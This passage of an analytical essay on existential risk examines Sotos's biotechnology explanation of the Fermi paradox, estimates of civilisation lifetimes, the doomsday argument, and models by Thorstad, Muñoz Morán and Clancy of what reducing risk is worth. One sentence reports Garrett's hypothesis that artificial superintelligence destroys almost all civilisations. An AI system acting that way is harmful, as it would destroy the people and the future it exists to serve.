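Sotos could answer that no civilisation's hazard can be close to zero once it has biotechnology. A minimum hazard would restore the filter, but the filter would take longer to act. If the safest civilisations faced a hazard of 0.01 percent a year, a tenth of the average in his example, it would take about 553,000 years of exposure before only one in 10^24 of them survived. If they were exposed for only a tenth of the time, it would take ten times as many calendar years.

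### Universal biotechnology and late settlement

The case for a minimum hazard rests on Sotos's claim that every technical civilisation will develop biotechnology to cure its genetic diseases. He expects any evolved species to have such diseases, because information is never passed perfectly from one generation to the next. He extends the argument to civilisations of networked machines, which could suffer epidemics of malicious software. He thinks such civilisations might be easier to attack, because designed software is probably less diverse than evolved organisms.

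This makes biotechnology likely but gives little indication of how dangerous it would be. The danger could be smaller for a species that lived in small, isolated groups, had a biology that made contagion difficult, or kept laboratories under strict control. Sotos has only Earth as an example, but he expects most civilisations to resemble it in the twentieth century, when medicine and public health produced a large, dense and mobile population on one planet before genetic engineering arrived.

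Sotos's explanation also depends on biotechnology arriving long before interstellar travel. He expects this order partly because individuals want to stay alive far more than they want to emigrate. The delay must be long enough that almost no civilisation survives to attempt settlement.

Suppose settlement becomes possible 5,000 years after the first threat, and that the Galaxy has produced 100 million civilisations.

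| Hazard per exposed year | Share of time exposed | Civilisations still present after 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | all | 670,000 |
| 0.1% | one-tenth | 61 million |
| 3% | all | none |
| 3% | one-tenth | about 30 |

At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, as in Sotos's own example, hundreds of thousands of civilisations would last long enough to try to settle other stars. Safe intervals matter much more here than they did for the figure of 56,000 years, because a civilisation can use them to build and launch ships. Even at 3 percent a year, safe intervals would leave about 30 civilisations able to try. If one succeeded and kept spreading, it could fill the Galaxy within a few million years.

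Sotos sets aside rapid growth in the number of settled planets partly because we do not see a full galaxy. That is a fair reason to think such growth has not happened in our Galaxy, but he is trying to explain why the Galaxy is empty, and for that he needs an independent reason why no civilisation gets that far.

### Other estimates of L

Sotos's paper seems to have drawn no direct published reply, but its results can be compared with later work on L. Rahvar and Rouhani use the lack of detected signals to set an upper limit on L. They assume that the Galaxy has about a million Earth-like habitable planets, that each produces one technical civilisation, and that a planet stays habitable for about 5 billion years. The expected number of civilisations at any time is then L divided by 5,000 years, so L can be at most about 5,000 years if that number is to be no more than one.

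In Sotos's model, where L is about 1/(EP), a limit of 5,000 years on L means an average hazard of at least 0.02 percent a year. Rahvar and Rouhani consider anything from 100,000 to 10 million habitable planets plausible, which would put the limit anywhere from 50,000 years down to 500. If only one planet in a thousand produced a civilisation, the limit would be a thousand times longer. They stress that the limit is an upper bound, not a prediction.

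They also find that lifetimes between 5,000 and 100,000 years are consistent with the silence, because several civilisations could exist at once without lasting long enough to notice one another. With an average lifetime of 100,000 years, about 20 would exist at a time and the hazard would be 0.001 percent a year. The absence of signals is therefore much easier to explain than the absence of settlers, since even one civilisation that spread widely would be hard to miss.

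Garrett proposes a much shorter L of 100 to 200 years, assuming that artificial superintelligence destroys almost all civilisations before they can settle other planets. That would leave one or two communicating civilisations in the Galaxy at his optimistic birth rate. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, suggests that he may be too pessimistic, since advanced AI might also help civilisations survive and spread.

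Technology could also outlast the species that built it. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) argues that the Drake equation overlooks this, because it ties technology to a living biosphere. Relics or machines might remain visible for millions of years after their makers die out. If so, a short L would not explain why astronomers have found none.

### Evidence from our own position

*Universal Doomsday* reaches a pessimistic conclusion without relying on our failure to detect other civilisations. If many civilisations became long-lived and enormous, most people in the universe would live in one of them. We live in a young civilisation on one planet, which is more likely if long-lived civilisations are rare.

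How much this lowers our prospects depends on the number of threats. In two of the paper's examples, a civilisation faces about three threats on average and has an even chance of surviving each. Its chance of surviving them all is close to 40 percent in both, before we take our own position into account. Long-lived civilisations contain a billion times as many people as short-lived ones.

Once we account for being in a young civilisation, the chance of survival falls to about 2 percent if the probability of additional threats drops off very steeply, and to about four in a million if each additional threat is three-quarters as likely as the one before. The average number of threats is almost the same in both examples, but a very long series is more likely in the second. Hardly anyone survives such a series, and our being in a young civilisation makes one more probable.

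The argument works only if we treat ourselves as chosen at random from all the people who actually exist. If we instead treat ourselves as chosen from all the people who might have existed, the effect cancels and our prospects are no worse than before. The three physicists who wrote the paper disagree about which assumption is right.

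## What a series of threats does to the value of reducing risk

Preventing a catastrophe is worth more if civilisation would go on to have a long future. If other threats are still to come, one of them may destroy civilisation a few decades later. The value of a defence against one threat therefore depends partly on the risk from the others.

Most researchers estimate the value of reducing risk by assuming how much good each future year or century would contain, multiplying that by the probability that civilisation lasts that long, and adding up the results. A defence is worth the amount by which it raises the total. For simplicity, they usually treat an existential catastrophe as extinction, so the periods after it add nothing to the total.

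### If the danger never ends

Toby Ord and Tom Adamczewski devised the simplest model, which both Thorstad and Muñoz Morán extend. Every century that civilisation survives has the same value, $v$, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, $r$. The expected value of the future is then

$$v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 999 if the risk is 0.1 percent.

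Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction $f$, from $r$ to $(1-f)r$. Their chance of surviving the century rises by $fr$. If they survive, they gain the century itself and the future after it, which together are worth $v/r$. The cut is therefore worth

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

The value of reducing this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Removing a tenth of a 20 percent risk gains a tenth of a century's worth of value, and so does removing a tenth of a 0.1 percent risk. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the expected future is shorter by the same factor. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain no more than one century's worth of value.

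Reducing risk by a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth ten years if the risk starts at 1 percent, but only six months if it starts at 20 percent.

Thorstad tries several changes to the model that might make risk reduction more valuable. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its number, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the first, cutting this century's 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of the number, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. Growth adds much more value when the risk is low. At 0.1 percent per century, the two figures are 100 and about 200,000 centuries. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every century, instead of only this one, is worth just five-ninths of a century at 20 percent.

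Critics of these calculations object mainly to the assumption that risk stays constant. They expect a richer civilisation to keep spending on safety, and they find it strange that the risk would stay the same as humanity grows and spreads. Thorstad accepts that the assumption is crucial. He argues that people who think the present risk is high can best justify placing a very high value on reducing it if they expect the risk to fall later.

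### If the danger ends after a while

Thorstad's time-of-perils model has $N$ dangerous centuries with risk $r$, followed by an endless future with a much lower risk, $r_l$. That safer future, for a civilisation that reaches it, is worth $V_{\text{safe}} = v(1-r_l)/r_l$. Cutting the risk by a fraction $f$ in the first century now gains

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + f\,r\,(1-r)^{N-1}\,V_{\text{safe}}.$$

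The first term is the gain within the dangerous period and cannot exceed $fv$. The second is the gain from the safer future, which people reach only if they also survive the other $N-1$ dangerous centuries. The table gives the value, in centuries like this one, of cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
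| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Each extra dangerous century reduces the second term by a fifth. After 50 such centuries, almost none of it remains, however safe the world later becomes. The later risk must also be very low for the cut to be worth much. If it is 1 percent per century, the cut is worth less than two centuries even when the dangerous period lasts only two centuries.

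Thorstad concludes that, within reason, people who think existential risk is low should be keener to reduce it. This is right for a cut of a given number of percentage points. For a cut of a given fraction, the answer is more complicated, because the second term of his formula is largest when $r$ is $1/N$. With ten dangerous centuries and a risk of 0.01 percent per century afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 9 centuries if $r$ is 1 percent, 39 if it is 10 percent, 27 if it is 20 percent and 4 if it is 40 percent. The value rises and then falls because a higher $r$ means both more risk this century, which makes the cut more valuable, and more risk in the remaining dangerous centuries, which makes it less valuable.

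The table also assumes that the later risk is known. Suppose there are nine chances in ten that it will be 1 percent per century and one chance in ten that it will be 0.0001 percent. The average risk is then 0.9 percent, which would make the safer future worth about 110 centuries. But averaging the value over the two possibilities gives about 100,000 centuries, nearly all of it from the lower risk. Anyone who thinks a very low later risk is even slightly possible should therefore value cutting the present risk much more than the table gives for their average estimate.

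If the risk falls towards zero fast enough for civilisation to have a chance of lasting forever, the expected value of the future is infinite in such a model, and so is the value of any cut in the present risk. Muñoz Morán proves that the expected value stays finite if the risk settles at some level above zero, even if the value of each year grows with the square or cube of time. Without such a floor, comparing two defences requires some other limit on the future, such as the time when usable energy runs out.

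### Longer protection and a second dangerous era

Thorstad mainly considers measures that work for one century. Muñoz Morán divides time into years and lets a measure, such as a law, last for any number of them. If the yearly risk is 0.2229 percent for a century and 0.01 percent afterwards, as before, and the universe lasts 10,000 years, halving the risk for the first five years is worth 28.6 years of a world like ours.

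Half is a very large reduction, so Muñoz Morán also considers a measure that removes only one ten-thousandth of the risk. The table converts the results into days and hours of today's world, assuming that every year has the same value.

| How long the measure works | Constant risk | One dangerous era | Two dangerous eras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 53 minutes | 16 hours | 13 hours |
| 5 years | 4 hours | 3.2 days | 2.7 days |
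| 50 years | 1.7 days | 32 days | 26 days |
| 500 years | 11 days | 76 days | 62 days |
| 2,000 years | 16 days | 114 days | 139 days |

Adding a second dangerous era lowers the value of measures that last up to 500 years by about 18 percent. (Muñoz Morán's text gives about 25 percent, but the detailed results show 18.) That drop is roughly what one would expect if civilisation had a four in five chance of surviving the second era. For a measure that lasts 2,000 years, the second era raises the value by more than a fifth, presumably because the measure is still working when that era arrives.

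With one dangerous era, extending a measure from 5 years to 50 multiplies its value by ten, but extending it from 50 to 500 only slightly more than doubles it, because most of the additional years fall after the danger has passed. Muñoz Morán doubts that many measures last longer than 50 years, because political and technical changes weaken them and because somebody else might have done the same thing later. If another government would have passed the same law five years later, much of the law's effect would have happened anyway. The model does not yet allow for this.

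The value of reducing risk depends far more on how the value of the future grows than on the number of eras. If the value of a year grows with the cube of time, as it might if civilisation spread through space in every direction, a measure that works for five years is worth about six million times as much as in the table. Muñoz Morán's results are therefore useful for comparing policies on the same growth path, but they are little guide to the absolute value of any policy until somebody can justify a particular path.

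### Defences against one threat or many

The second term of Thorstad's formula already describes a series of $N$ equally dangerous threats, one per century. The same reasoning works for threats of any size and spacing. Let $p_i$ now be the total risk from threat $i$ (called $q_i$ earlier), and let $V$ be the value of the future after the whole series. Cutting the first threat's risk by a fraction $f$ gains

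$$f\,p_1\prod_{i=2}^{n}(1-p_i)\,V.$$

The product is the chance of surviving all the later threats. The formula leaves out the value of the years before the series ends, which is a fair approximation if $V$ is large.

The gain from defending against one threat shrinks as more threats follow, whereas a general defence can help against each of them. The next table shows the gains as shares of $V$, assuming that every threat carries a 10 percent risk.

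| Threats in the series | Chance of surviving all of them | Gain from cutting the first by a tenth | Gain from cutting all of them by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.66% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.39% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 12% | 0.14% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.006% | 0.4% |

If nine more threats follow the first, weakening the first gains only 39 percent of what it would gain if none followed. Weakening all ten gains 10.5 times as much as weakening only the first. Eliminating one risk completely would gain 3.9 percent of $V$, slightly less than cutting all ten by a tenth. The value of a general defence, which weakens every threat, peaks at about ten threats of this size and then declines, because survival becomes unlikely with or without it.

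A general defence also has to last. If it weakens the first three threats and then fails, it is worth about three times as much as a defence against the first threat alone, instead of the more than ten times it would be worth if it lasted. Muñoz Morán guesses that few measures work for more than 50 years. If threats arrive a century apart, a defence that lasts 50 years may face only one of them, even if it could have stopped many. To last longer, a stock of filters would need replacing, and a team that can design vaccines quickly would need new members.

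Nobody knows how many threats lie ahead, and using an average number can greatly understate the value of reducing risk. Suppose there is an even chance that no threats follow the first and an even chance that 98 do. The average is 49, and a civilisation facing exactly 49 further threats would have a 0.6 percent chance of surviving them. But its overall chance of surviving after the first threat is slightly over 50 percent, so weakening that threat is worth almost 90 times as much as we would calculate from the average. Nearly all of that value comes from the possibility that no more threats follow.

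How likely that is depends on whether the time of perils hypothesis is true. Rethink Priorities lists 18 premises that may be needed for one influential version, in which AI that shares human aims ends the danger and a very long and valuable future follows. It suggests that the probability of all 18 being true could reasonably be below 1 percent. This figure is a judgement, since Rethink Priorities doesn't give a probability for each premise and allows that some may be unnecessary. Eighteen independent premises that were each 80 percent likely would have a joint probability of about 2 percent, but the figure would be much higher if several tended to be true together.

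Reducing risk could still be important if the probability were below 1 percent, because the $V$ it multiplies could be enormous. Rethink Priorities points out that anyone relying on this argument must be comfortable basing decisions on small chances of very large benefits. Its report also says that widespread animal suffering could make the future bad overall, in which case $V$ would be negative and reducing the risk would do harm.

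### How other threats change the cost of a biosecurity programme

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) shows how much the other threats can affect a practical estimate. He starts from Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's analysis of a hypothetical $250 billion programme that reduces the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1 percent of its current level. They assumed that, without extinction, a population of 10 billion would live on Earth for a million years. Under one of their methods for estimating the biological risk, the programme costs $18 to $50 per year of human life saved.

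That estimate leaves out the risk from everything else, which Thorstad calls background risk, a much wider category than the natural hazard discussed earlier. If the total risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 per year of life, even if the programme works forever. If it works for only one century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. Thorstad puts the cost of the best global health charities at about $100 per year of life.

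Thorstad mostly sets the time of perils aside, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Suppose the total risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and negligible afterwards. A programme that works only in the first century would then cost $22 to $63 per year of life, close to the original estimate. If the danger lasted ten centuries, the cost would be about $130 to $370, even with the same programme and biological risk, because the danger from other sources would last longer.

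Thorstad also warns against describing benefits as changes in the chance of surviving over the whole future, because a change that sounds tiny can require very low risk in every century. Bostrom had argued that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, assuming humanity could otherwise last a billion years. If the risk is the same in every century, even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires a risk below about two in a million per century. On a smaller scale, raising the chance of surviving all ten threats in the table from 35 to 36 percent would mean reducing the first threat's risk from 10 percent to 7.4 percent. How hard that is depends on the first threat and can't be judged from the change in overall survival.

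### What a fixed risk per century hides

Thorstad's model and Ord and Adamczewski's model both give every dangerous century the same risk. A century with one short threat and a long safe interval can therefore look the same as a century of low but constant danger, even though the two need different defences.

In the earlier series, each threat is open for 20 years at a hazard of 0.2 percent a year and 80 safe years follow, so the hazard averages 0.04 percent a year over the century. A defence that is ready when the threat opens, halves the hazard and lasts 20 years would cover the entire dangerous period and reduce the cumulative risk by 2 percentage points. Using the average hazard would give a reduction of only 0.4 percentage points, a fifth of the true amount.

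Using the average hazard can also overstate a defence's value. If a similar defence takes 15 years to build and then lasts for the rest of the century, it helps during only five years of danger and removes 0.005 from the cumulative risk. Calculated with the average hazard, the reduction would be 0.017, more than three times as much. Muñoz Morán avoids part of this problem by counting in years, but still gives every year within an era the same risk.

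Safe intervals also have value because people live through them. Suppose that ten threats of this kind are followed by 10,000 safe years. Halving the hazard of the first threat gains civilisation about 139 years if the threats follow without a break, and about 150 if 80-year intervals separate them. If only 1,000 safe years follow the series, the gains are 17 and 29 years. The intervals therefore account for little of the gain when the expected future after the last threat is vast, and for much more of it when that future is shorter.

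### When delaying the danger is worth the cost

Postponing a danger might be worthwhile even if nobody can prevent it. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether the world would gain from pausing science for a year. In his model, a time of perils begins once science allows small groups to engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones, and from then on everyone faces an additional yearly risk of death. The pause delays the start of this period by a year.

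The pause would also deprive people of a year's worth of improvements in income and health. Clancy estimates that research takes 20 years to produce useful technology in the richest countries, and that the technology takes another 54 to reach the average person. The dangers could spread much faster, because an engineered virus would cross borders within weeks. Clancy gives later years less weight by assuming a 2 percent chance each year that the world changes too much for past trends to help predict a policy's effects.

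He estimates the size and date of the danger from a forecasting tournament of specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Both groups' answers fit with the danger starting around 2037 or 2038, about 15 years after he began the work. The superforecasters' answers imply an additional risk of death of 0.0021 percent a year, and the biosecurity specialists' answers imply 0.0385 percent.

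Clancy expresses the return on a dollar spent on science as a multiple of the benefit of giving that dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The table shows how this return depends on when the danger starts.

| Additional yearly risk of death | Starts in 15 years | Starts next year | Has already started |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0021% (superforecasters) | 326 | 325 | 330 |
| 0.0385% (specialists) | 239 | 227 | 305 |
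| 0.132% | 43 | 0 | 251 |

If the danger starts next year, science is worth continuing as long as the additional risk is below 0.132 percent a year. If it starts in 15 years, this break-even risk rises by about 17 percent, to 0.1545 percent a year. Covid-19 killed roughly 0.1 percent of the world's people in 2021, so at the higher break-even risk, engineered diseases would kill about one and a half times as many people every year.

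The date when the danger starts makes so little difference because the pause removes one year of danger in either case. If the danger starts later, the people who would have died in that year have already lived longer, so they lose fewer years. The date matters more if it has already passed, because a pause then saves nobody from the new viruses. In that case, the return on science stays positive even at risks that would otherwise justify stopping.

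These results are less precise than the break-even figures suggest. When Clancy used more realistic assumptions about population and health, the returns fell by about four-fifths, to 68 on the superforecasters' figures and 48 on the specialists', but the break-even risk for a start in 15 years fell only to 0.1315 percent. The specialists' forecasts come from just 14 people. In the main model, once the danger starts, it continues until the world changes beyond recognition. If a year of science also brought the end of the danger forward by a year, the dangerous period would be no longer than before, and a pause would be much less useful. Clancy thinks this is plausible, because researchers moved quickly to work on AIDS and Covid-19, and both groups of forecasters expected the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic to decline after 2050.

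The figures so far count deaths but not the loss of the future that an extinction would prevent. When Clancy includes that loss, whether a pause is better depends on how much that future is worth. The expected loss from one more year of danger is roughly the yearly risk of extinction multiplied by the value of everything that would have followed. The specialists' answers imply a risk of one in 4,375 a year, which makes a pause better if that future is worth more than 95 to 472 years of today's world, depending on the version of the model. The superforecasters' answers imply a risk of one in 625,000 a year, so the future would have to be worth more than about 19,000 to 91,000 such years.

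Clancy finds the superforecasters more credible, partly because the participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. He puts the chance that faster science is not worth the danger at about 6 percent. He leaves the question open because a small chance of losing a very long future could outweigh the benefits in all the other cases.

Later threats reduce the expected value of surviving earlier ones. Suppose the future after the time of perils would be worth 1,000 years of today's world if nothing else threatened it. On the specialists' figures, that is more than enough to justify a pause in science. But if nine further threats each carried a 10 percent risk, and most of the value lay beyond them, the future would be worth only about 390 years. In the simpler version of Clancy's model, a pause is justified only if the future is worth at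 least 472 years, so continuing with science would be the better choice.
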